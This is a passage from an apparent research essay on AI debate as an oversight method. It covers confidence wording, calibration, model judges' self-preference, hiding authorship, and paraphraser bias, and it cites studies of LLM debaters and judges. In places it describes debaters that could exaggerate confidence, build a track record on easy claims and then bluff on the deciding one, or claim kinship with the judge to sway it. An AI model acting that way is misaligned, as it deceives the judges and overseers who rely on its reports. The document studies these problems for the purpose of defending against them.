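"Almost certainly" is harder to classify, because deleting it from "almost certainly rules out" leaves the stronger claim "rules out". Deleting "possibly" changes a claim even more. A paraphraser that deletes confidence words would therefore make tentative claims sound firm, as models already do by accident. The judge would need a standing note explaining that the house style omits these words, and that a claim without them shows only that a debater asserted it.

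The paraphraser also shouldn't merge a condition with a confidence word. The UN climate panel's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) recommends that when one finding depends on another, the certainty of each be evaluated separately. Suppose Debater A is 95% sure that the trial rules out the benefit if dropout was equal, and there is a 70% chance that it was. The overall chance that the trial rules out the benefit could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on how unequal dropout would affect the result. "Probably rules out" would hide the condition that dropout was equal, which the debaters need to argue about.

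### Calibration and the Brier score

A speaker is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence are true. The Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities is. For *N* claims, where *f* is the probability given to a claim and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, the score is:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

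Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If claims of a certain kind are true at a rate *r*, and the judge gives each of them probability *f*, the expected score is:

*r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*f* − *r*)²

The last term is the cost of believing *f* when the true rate is *r*.

Suppose a calibrated debater makes half its claims at 90% confidence and half at 60%. A judge who sees these figures and believes them has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, an average of 0.165. A judge who knows only that 75% of the claims are true scores 0.1875, so removing the confidence levels makes the judge's estimates less accurate.

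Suppose a debater always says 95% and is right 55% of the time. A judge who believes the 95% gets an average Brier score of 0.4075, far worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50%. A judge who ignores the stated confidence and uses the true rate of 55% gets 0.2475. Removing the expressed confidence loses no information here, because the debater sounds equally sure of everything.

Real debaters may be overconfident but still more confident in claims that are more likely to be true. The last row of the table describes a debater that is right 80% of the time when it states 99% confidence and 50% of the time when it states 90%.

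| Debater | Judge believes the stated confidence | Judge knows only the overall accuracy | Judge knows the accuracy at each stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, at 90% and 60% | 0.165 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Always says 95%, right 55% of the time | 0.4075 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Overconfident but informative | 0.303 | 0.2275 | 0.205 |

Believing a debater's stated confidence is better than flattening it when the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than the variance in accuracy between confidence levels. That variance is 0.0225 for both the calibrated debater and the overconfident but informative one. The average squared gap is 0 for the calibrated debater, so believing the stated confidence is better. For the overconfident one it is 0.098, so flattening is better, though knowing the debater's past accuracy is better than either.

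The middle column overstates how well flattening works, because it assumes the judge knows how accurate the debater is overall, and the judge can't learn that from claims with the confidence words deleted. A judge who treated every flattened claim by the calibrated debater as certain would score 0.25, no better than guessing.

### Whether debaters' confidence tracks the truth

The evidence so far suggests that debaters' confidence in winning is a poor guide to whether they will win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) describes 60 policy debates between ten models, in which each debater privately estimated its chance of winning after every speech. The estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end, although two opponents' actual chances must average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. When models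 debated copies of themselves and the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

These estimates also varied little. The models' opening estimates had a standard deviation of about 8 points, while college debaters in an earlier study gave a similar average, 65%, but with a standard deviation of 35 points. Even if a model's estimates exactly tracked its true chances, variation this small would improve the Brier score by only about 0.006.

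Prasad and Nguyen didn't test whether the debaters' claims were true, and a model that is overconfident about winning can still be well calibrated about a drug trial. They also couldn't reliably establish who had won, because their model judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves. The models date from early 2025 or before. Their result is still a good reason not to trust a debater's confidence in its assigned answer, which it would have to defend whatever it thought. Confidence in individual claims is more promising, but nobody seems to have measured how well it predicts whether they are true in debates.

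Other aspects of presentation might give clues about what a debater believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which rewording didn't change any model's answer, then had the models debate both sides with a weaker model as judge. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the difference comes from how they write, a paraphraser might remove a clue that helps the judge.

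However, the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides wrote at the same time, it chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which debater argued for it, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs played a large part. A debater arguing for an opinion it shared with the judge would then have an advantage unrelated to its prose.

Their other result suggests the opposite. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the side that model believed and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If clarity is partly a sign that the debater doesn't believe its case, a paraphraser that makes both sides equally clear could help the judge. The questions had no correct answers, and the researchers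 didn't measure confidence words, so we can't tell from this study whether a paraphraser should keep those words. Restyling the same debates and judging them again would show whether debaters' advantage when they believe their side depends on their wording.

### How judges react to stated uncertainty

Model judges can penalise a correct answer for sounding unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) added phrases like "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing whether they were correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with a confident phrase and 73.7% with an expression of doubt. The acceptance rate of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 95.0% to 47.8% with doubt added, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers with doubt than without it.

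The judges had a reference answer, so they could have ignored the phrases completely. A debate judge has no reference answer, so it has more reason to rely on wording. The judges tested were all models from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to the phrases, so a current judge may do better.

Most of these judges also slightly favored plain statements over confident phrases. This weakens the usual case for deleting confident phrases, since they may already hurt the debater who uses them. The greater danger is that a debater who hedges honestly loses to one who states everything flatly. When GPT-4o compared a correct answer with a wrong one, it chose correctly 93.3% of the time if both were plain and 93.1% if both expressed doubt, but 88.3% if only the correct answer expressed doubt.

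Nine human judges did the same marking task and were about as accurate on plain answers (87.3%) as on answers that expressed doubt (87.0%). They had the reference answers too, so this doesn't show that people ignore confidence when they can't check the facts.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they found the unconfident one more credible.

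The best argument for letting the judge see a debater's confidence is that if Debater A says "certainly" and Debater B proves the claim wrong, the judge has a reason to doubt Debater A's other claims. Deleting "certainly" would make bluffing less risky. But participants in the witness experiments knew that the witnesses had made mistakes, while a debate judge often has only the opponent's word that a debater has made one.

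Judges may need help to use confidence this way. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they know nothing else about the speaker, but stop relying on it once they have evidence of the speaker's calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated speakers but children aged five and six did not, so the ability to take calibration into account isn't automatic. It is an open question whether model judges have it.

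A debate system should also record a speaker's confidence before the exchange begins or when a claim first appears, because confidence stated later can be misleading. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an officer could turn an eyewitness's hesitant identification into a confident one by telling the witness it was clearly right. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, they conclude that an eyewitness's confidence is informative only at the first identification. Models in debates had no such coaching, but their confidence also rose without good reason.

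### Borrowing a fixed scale

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already use fixed vocabularies for probability. The table compares the terms set by Mastrandrea and colleagues with those in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

| Climate panel | Probability | US intelligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
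| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A claim at 60% is "likely" on the intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the climate scale. The intelligence scale suits debate better because its bands don't overlap. On the climate scale, "likely" can describe a claim at 70% or one at 99%.

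Readers misinterpret words like "very likely" when no numbers accompany them. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. In a study of the climate terms led by David Budescu, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, although it was defined as over 90%. A judge who reads a calibrated debater's 90% as 70% gets a worse Brier score on those claims, 0.13 instead of 0.09. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, but Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then only 40% of people gave figures that matched the definitions. Budescu suspected that people's own opinions about the events had influenced their answers.

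Both vocabularies also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is. A debater might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to an unfamiliar company failing, but the estimate for the coin has solid grounds, while the one for the company may be a guess. Mastrandrea and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence on a five-level confidence scale, which shouldn't be read as a probability. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A debate scale should likewise measure only likelihood and leave the debaters to argue about the evidence.

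Trained professionals don't use these systems consistently. National Intelligence University partly blames the intelligence directive for not defining its confidence levels. *Confident, likely, or both* reports similar criticism of the climate framework. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that very few of the thousands of assessments they handled used the intelligence scale.

A paraphraser would also have to guess what a debater meant by "probably". Belem and colleagues found that models often change a claim's certainty even when told to preserve it. It would be safer for the debater to choose a level from the scale and for the program to lock it. If the debater gives an exact figure, the program should keep it instead of replacing it with a band.

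### Choosing between four policies

The table shows how each policy would treat Debater A's claim. The "unless" stays in every version, and the past record is invented.

| Policy | What the judge reads | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete confidence words | "The trial rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, unless dropout differed between arms." | Debaters sound equally sure of everything. | The judge may treat a guess as a firm claim. |
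| Keep them verbatim | "The trial almost certainly rules out …" | Debaters are calibrated and the judge understands their wording. | Honest hedging can lose to flat assertion. |
| Use a fixed scale | "The trial almost certainly (95–99%) rules out …" | Debaters are calibrated but the judge might misread their words. | A debater can always choose the top level. |
| Use a separate field with a past record | The claim without confidence words. Beside it: "Stated confidence 95–99%. Earlier claims at this level were right 71% of the time." | People can check many of the debater's earlier claims. | The record may not apply to the claims that matter most. |

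Keeping a debater's expressions of confidence verbatim, as a court interpreter would with a hesitant witness, seems the worst choice for debaters trained to win. It relies on debaters to be honest about their confidence and on judges to read hedges correctly, and there is evidence against both. Stating confidence on a fixed scale prevents some of the misreading but not the dishonesty.

Putting a debater's confidence in a separate field, alongside its track record, lets the judge correct for exaggeration. If a debater says it is 95% confident in every claim but is right 55% of the time, the judge can treat its 95% as 55%. But the record can only include claims that someone has been able to check, and these will mostly be things like calculations, code and quotations. A debater might be accurate about these and unreliable about the causes of a disease. It could also build up a good record on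 easy claims and then bluff on the one that decides the debate. If 95 of its first 100 claims at a given confidence level were right, one false claim would lower its record only from 95% to 94%.

A judge also can't tell from the record which of two copies of the same model is defending the false answer. Suppose claims made with 90% confidence are right 85% of the time when the debater is defending the true answer and 50% of the time when it is defending the false one. If both sides make equally many such claims, their shared record is 67.5%, which is too low for the first debater and too high for the second. Training also changes the debaters, so new results would have to replace old ones.

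Developers could encourage honesty by subtracting a multiple of the Brier score from the debater's reward on claims that someone later checks. The expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true rate, so if this penalty were the only incentive, the debater would do best by reporting its real estimate. But the debater is also rewarded for winning, and exaggeration may help it win. Saying 95% instead of 55% about a claim that is true 55% of the time adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score. If a win is worth 1 and the exaggeration raises the chance of winning by 8 percentage points, the multiple has to exceed 0.5 for exaggerating to lower the expected reward.

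For now, the most defensible default is to delete the debater's confidence words, tell the judge they have been removed, and keep every condition and every probability that is part of the claim. If a claim makes no sense without its "possibly", the paraphraser should keep the word. Meanwhile, the system can ask debaters to give a number for their confidence in each important claim, store the numbers out of the judge's sight, and check a sample. The judge should see the numbers only once these checks show that debaters are right more often when they claim to be surer. An easy way to improve the numbers is to tell debaters to consider why their opponent might win. When Prasad and Nguyen did this with models, confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, instead of the usual 10 or 11.

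## Hiding which model wrote an argument

An argument can show which model wrote it even without its confidence words. This is a problem when the judge is a model that favours its own writing, a bias called self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that self-preference arises partly because models can recognise text they wrote. If this hypothesis is right, a paraphraser that hides the author should make the judge fairer.

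### When authorship can affect a debate

If both debaters are copies of one model, self-preference shouldn't favour either side, even when the judge is a third copy, because both debaters' turns look equally like the judge's own writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart texts that one model had written using different methods of choosing its next word. For any two methods, the classifier was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most debate experiments use two copies of one model, so self-preference probably had little effect on their results.

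Authorship matters when the debaters differ and one resembles the judge. For example, a developer might have its new model debate a rival company's, with an older version of its own model as judge. Training can also make two copies of the same model differ. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems and found that the more strongly they adapted a model, the easier it was to tell from the original. If a developer trains one copy to defend solutions and another to criticise them, one may stay more similar to the judge than the other.

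### Two swapped words and a paraphrase

Mahbub and Feng tested the self-recognition hypothesis with five open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about passages of about 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each answer. It then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with access to the passage. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. They focused mainly on harmful self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer over a competitor's right one.

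DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner against other models 73% of the time, but it won only 66% of the time according to the answer key. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it (0.63). This doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a judge may pick as its own whichever answer it rates as correct.

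To test the cause, the researchers had another model replace two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the competitor's right answer more often. Four other judges showed the same pattern. Their accuracy in the harmful cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, but their overall self-recognition fell by only 1 to 3 points. Recognition may therefore not explain the whole change.

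Human annotators who compared 500 answers with the altered versions found no difference in quality, and the word swaps affected verdicts much less when the judge had written neither answer. The swaps therefore probably didn't change verdicts just by making the judge's answer worse. When the researchers also counted cases where the judge's own answer was right, the swaps raised accuracy for six of the nine judges and lowered it for three, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points.

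Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased. They explain this by saying that a judge can favour an answer because its style is familiar or because it agrees with the content. When both answers have the same style, agreement becomes the main influence, and a judge usually agrees with its own answer.

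They tested this by swapping the reasons, so each option came with a reason written by the model that had rejected it. The three larger judges became more willing to choose the competitor's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves, which suggests that a familiar style can outweigh a judge's belief about which answer is right. But a larger model may also write a more convincing reason, and the swap can't separate the effect of style from that of quality. The smaller judges became more likely to keep their own wrong option when the competitor had written the reason for it.

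The paraphrase result is a reason for caution about rewriting debaters' arguments, but the experiment didn't test the proposed setup. The judge was also the paraphraser, and it rewrote only the competitor's answer. Paraphrasing may have removed part of the competitor's argument along with its style, and Mahbub and Feng report checking the quality of the synonyms but not of these paraphrases. They also acknowledge that they haven't explored what happens when both answers change.

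*Beyond the Surface* comes closer, because a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in the same style. Self-preference fell for the two small judges described earlier, and also for Llama-3.1-70B (from 3.3% to 1.4%) and Qwen2.5-72B (from 2.0% to 1.2%). Rewriting both sides with an outside model therefore looks more promising than having the judge rewrite one, though neither of the styles tested was neutral.

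If the bias also comes from beliefs that the judge shares with a debater, a paraphraser can't remove that part without changing what the debaters argue. Shared beliefs also won't always favour the debater that resembles the judge, because researchers may assign that debater an answer that both it and the judge think is wrong.

### How much self-preference is left after a fair comparison

There may also be much less self-preference to remove than early studies suggested. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that tests for harmful self-preference use only questions the judge got wrong. Those questions tend to be hard for the judge, so it might choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. To test this, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and ask the judge to choose again.

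Let *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) be the probability that the judge prefers answer *A* to answer *B* on question *x*. The judge's own answer is *o*<sub>J</sub>, the competitor's is *o*<sub>R</sub>, and *o*<sub>K</sub> comes from a third model that did as badly against the competitor as the judge did. The excess preference on that question is:

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, *o*<sub>J</sub>, *o*<sub>R</sub>) − *s*(*x*, *o*<sub>K</sub>, *o*<sub>R</sub>)

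The remaining self-preference is the average of Δ over all these questions. For example, on the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used, Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% and other models' wrong answers 28.8%. Only the 6.5-point difference depended on Llama-4-Scout having written the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way and attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Only about half of the results remained statistically significant. But the results varied widely. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess preference of 23.3 points for its own wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

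The correction weakens Mahbub and Feng's findings less than the average suggests. Two of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues reran, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, favoured their own wrong answers slightly less than other models' wrong answers. But Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference only in their three larger judges. Of those three, Roytburg and colleagues reran only Llama-4-Scout, which kept some of its bias.

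The baseline may also remove more than uncertainty. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model may choose that model's wrong answer because it agrees with the answer. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge. This fits the idea that much of what looks like self-preference comes from shared belief, which hiding the author wouldn't change.

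Researchers disagree about whether more capable judges are less biased. *Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its answers. Stronger models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. A more capable judge therefore won't necessarily ignore who wrote an argument.

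### Blind judging and author labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of style by giving judges no generated prose. Ten current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The selections still contained clues to which model made them, since a simple classifier identified it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

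Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The estimated self-preference was then 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.18 points with those two judges included, but another analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant effect.

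This seems to conflict with the paraphrase experiment, where removing the difference in style made self-preference worse. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. The reading questions had right answers, and the judge had already committed to an answer for each, while a set of story elements gives the judge less to agree or disagree with because there is no right answer. Debates are more like the reading questions, since they usually have two definite answers.

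The judges showed bias once they saw labels. Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The first label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

The researchers also tried this with 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, had rewritten in one style. The "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall score out of 10, but lowered the score for feasibility by about 0.1. The true author made no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the rewriting hid the author, because the researchers had deliberately compared proposals that the judge had scored almost equally without labels.

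A neutral rewrite is of little use if the judge learns from another source which model wrote the argument. The labels "Debater A" and "Debater B" don't reveal this, but the judge's instructions shouldn't mention that one debater is a copy of the judge, and file names or tags shouldn't identify the models.

A debater could also label its own argument by writing, "As another copy of the model judging this debate, I reached the same conclusion you will." It isn't clear whether a judge would respond to this as it does to a label from the researchers, but the claim wouldn't have to be true to influence the judge. The sample house style should include a rule to delete statements about which model wrote a turn, unless the debate is about that.

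### How much of the author's identity survives

Source attribution means working out which model wrote a text from the text alone. Researchers usually train a classifier on many labelled examples to do this. A judge without such training will probably notice less. The four additional judges in Mahbub and Feng's study recognised their own answers between 8% and 76% of the time.

Style instructions to the debaters won't do much to hide which model wrote an argument. When Sun and colleagues told four models to write plain text without lists or bold type, their classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With five well-known chat models writing normally, its accuracy was 97.1%. Shuffling the words of a text hardly made any difference, so the choice of words must provide much of the evidence. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when another model rephrased or translated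 the texts.

Other studies found larger drops. Modarres and colleagues had a classifier choose between models from eight families. They paraphrased the texts, removed the opening and closing words and the formatting, changed everything to lower case, and deleted the punctuation. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) used passages about financial risk written by seven models. A model from a different family paraphrased the passages, and a separate test used versions restyled to resemble the risk sections of company reports.

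| Classifier | Original text | After paraphrase | After heavier rewriting | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modarres and colleagues, eight models | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| Armstrong, seven models, trained on original text | 98.7% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 14.3% |
| Armstrong, seven models, training included rewritten text | – | Over 99% | Over 99% | 14.3% |

In the last two rows, a classifier trained only on original passages could no longer reliably identify the authors after the rewriting, but one whose training included rewritten passages identified them almost perfectly. The comparison isn't exact, because one classifier relied mainly on words and the other on sequences of characters. But the second could only have succeeded if the rewritten text contained plenty of evidence about its author. When Armstrong left the restyled passages out of the training but kept other kinds of rewriting,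 accuracy on the restyled passages was still 83.4%.

These passages all came from similar prompts on one subject, so the models that wrote them may have been easier to identify than they would be in a debate. Short turns also help to hide which model is writing. With 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text, Modarres and colleagues could identify the model 22% to 27% of the time. But a judge reads several turns from each debater, and arguments seem especially revealing. Without rewriting, the researchers' classifier identified which model wrote arguments and advice 95% of the time.

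A judge that has never seen restyled turns is like the classifier trained on original text, and may fail to recognise the author because the style is unfamiliar. A judge trained on thousands of restyled debates is more like the classifier in the last row. It could learn to recognise whatever traces of the author survive paraphrasing, even if nobody asks it to identify anyone.

Training would encourage a judge to recognize which model wrote an argument only if authorship helped to predict the right verdict. Suppose one model defends the true answer in 70% of the training debates. A judge that learns to spot this model and always votes for it will be right 70% of the time without following the argument. Assigning the answers at random removes that incentive. But if the debaters choose their own answers, the better model will usually be right more often, and training will reward the judge for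 recognizing it.

Developers who want to know whether a paraphraser hides the author should train their test classifier on restyled turns, because one trained on the originals could make the paraphraser look much more effective than it is.

### Choosing the paraphraser's model family

The safest paraphraser seems to be one from a different model family than the judge and both debaters. If it shares a family with one debater, that debater's turns may already be close to its style and need few changes, while the opponent's turns would need more, with more risk of changing their meaning. A paraphraser from the judge's family would cause the same problem whenever one debater resembles the judge. Nobody has shown that this happens in debates, but the possibility is a reason not to have the judge paraphrase the arguments, even if it rewrites both sides.

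The evidence that judges favour text from their own model family is weak. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without replacement answers from the judge's own family, and the results hardly changed. If judges strongly favoured their own family, leaving those answers out should have made more difference. An accurate paraphraser from the judge's family would therefore be better than an outside one that often distorts arguments.

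Any traces the paraphraser itself leaves are less of a concern. The classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained identified which model had done a rewriting task only 36% of the time, probably because the source text left the model few choices. Any traces that remain will be in both debaters' turns.

Developers often won't need to hide which model wrote an argument. A company training two copies of one model can choose the paraphraser that best preserves arguments, whatever its model family. If the debaters are different models, the company can choose a judge unrelated to either, as Mahbub and Feng recommend for model judges in general. It can also run each debate twice, swapping the debaters' answers, so that any preference for one debater helps the true answer once and the false answer once.

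Changing the judge's instructions can also reduce self-preference, which fell by 31.5% on average when Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on several separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. This leaves the debaters' words unchanged, so it is worth trying before a paraphraser used only to hide the author.

To measure a paraphraser's effect on self-preference, researchers could adapt the baseline from Roytburg and colleagues. They would have the judge's own model and an equally capable model each defend the same false answer against the same opponent. If the judge's model wins more often, and the gap shrinks when the judge reads paraphrased turns, the paraphraser is probably reducing self-preference.

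## When the paraphraser favours one side

Even a trusted paraphraser unrelated to both debaters can favour one of the answers, because its training has made it lean towards particular answers in medicine, politics and many other subjects. Tilt is a systematic tendency to strengthen arguments for one side and weaken those for the other. Unlike ordinary meaning drift, which can hurt either debater, tilt keeps hurting the debater whose answer differs from the one the paraphraser gives when asked the question directly.

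### Two restylings of one turn

Debater A's turn about the medical trial read:

> The trial (n = 412) almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, unless dropout differed between arms; my opponent's '12% relative reduction' is noise.

A paraphraser that already thinks the treatment is useless might write:

> The trial (n = 412) almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, as long as dropout was similar in both arms. The '12% relative reduction' that Debater B cites is therefore chance variation.

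One that thinks the treatment works might write:

> The trial (n = 412) appears to rule out a benefit above 3 percentage points, but only if dropout was the same in both arms. Debater B cites a '12% relative reduction', which Debater A regards as chance variation.

Both versions keep every locked span and sound neutral. The sympathetic version turns the exception into a reassuring assumption, and its "therefore" makes the dismissal of the 12% look like a result of the trial. That could backfire if Debater B attacks the inference, but a judge who misses the gap will think the original argument was more complete than it was. The unsympathetic version weakens "almost certainly" to "appears", makes equal dropout a requirement, and presents the dismissal as one debater's opinion.

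Models do make changes like these. In an example from *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model had to make a news item less emotional while preserving its facts and core viewpoints. It rewrote an accusation about Donald Trump's stance on civil rights to say that the stance was "viewed as" permitting discrimination and that a change "could permit" it. The prompt also asked for a conservative style, so the example shows which words can weaken an accusation, but not whether the model would have chosen them without that instruction.

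A paraphraser can also repair an argument. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating legal texts into formal logic added assumptions, for example about harm, that the texts didn't contain. A paraphraser could similarly supply a missing step in an argument that appeared often in its training data, and could make an unfamiliar argument more like a familiar one.

### Evidence that rewriting shifts opinions

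The most direct evidence comes from social media posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models rewrite short texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The table shows how often a rewrite ended up on the opposite side from the original.

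| Topic | Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Turn a sentence into a post | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.2% | 31.6% |
| Death penalty | Turn a sentence into a post | 11.2% | 1.6% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| School uniforms | Turn a sentence into a post | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Feminism | Improve a post | 0.9% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 60.8% |
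| Acknowledging climate change | Improve a post | 0.6% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 56.7% |

These rates would probably be much lower in a debate. The models were making posts more polished or engaging, and the classifiers were only 82% to 93% accurate, depending on the topic. Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and called climate change a hoax, and a model rewrote it as a sincere warning. A debater who writes "the treatment does not work" is harder to misread, and a checker should catch a complete reversal.

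The smaller shifts, where a rewrite stays on the original side, are more worrying. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that even in these rewrites, every model moved opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Telling Gemma to support conservative views weakened its bias in favour of abortion, and a strong enough instruction reversed it, so the classifiers were evidently measuring a real effect. The direction of the shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion the model gave when asked, but the models spoke favourably of atheism and still tended to shift posts against it. A paraphraser's stated opinion therefore won't always predict which side it will help.

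The evidence is much weaker for plain facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models true and deliberately altered structured facts to put into sentences. The sentences about altered facts scored only 0.049 lower for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model classified facts as true, altered or fictional correctly only 54% of the time, so many of the false ones may not have conflicted with anything it had learned. Still, medium-sized models were slightly more faithful to the facts they classed as altered than to those they classed as true.

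In one exception, Llama 4 Scout, given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, wrote the correct year, 1620. Locking numbers so that the paraphraser can't change them would prevent this error. But a paraphraser has more ways to favour a side when it rewrites an argument than when it rewrites an isolated fact, because it also chooses the connecting words and the emphasis. On the current evidence, this bias looks like a bigger risk in debates about policy or values than in debates about code.

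*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that, overall, summaries were less partisan than the original articles, but that pro-Republican articles received neutral summaries more often than anti-Republican ones. Similarly, a house style could tone down both debaters, but one more than the other. However, a paraphraser has less opportunity than a summariser to take sides by leaving things out.

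### Strong positions and the middle

Models sometimes move an argument towards a neutral position. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without the model to end up neutral on the question. This doesn't measure paraphrasing, because the model had written much of the text in these essays.

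A larger experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave each writer a version from one of three AI models to edit. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model rewrote the writer's full paragraph. This is closer to debate, because each writer had already taken a position. An instruction to sound neutral might make arguments seem less extreme and confident, but nobody seems to have measured the two effects together.

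A pull towards the middle needn't favour either side. In a simple model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, rewriting changes an opinion *x* to:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

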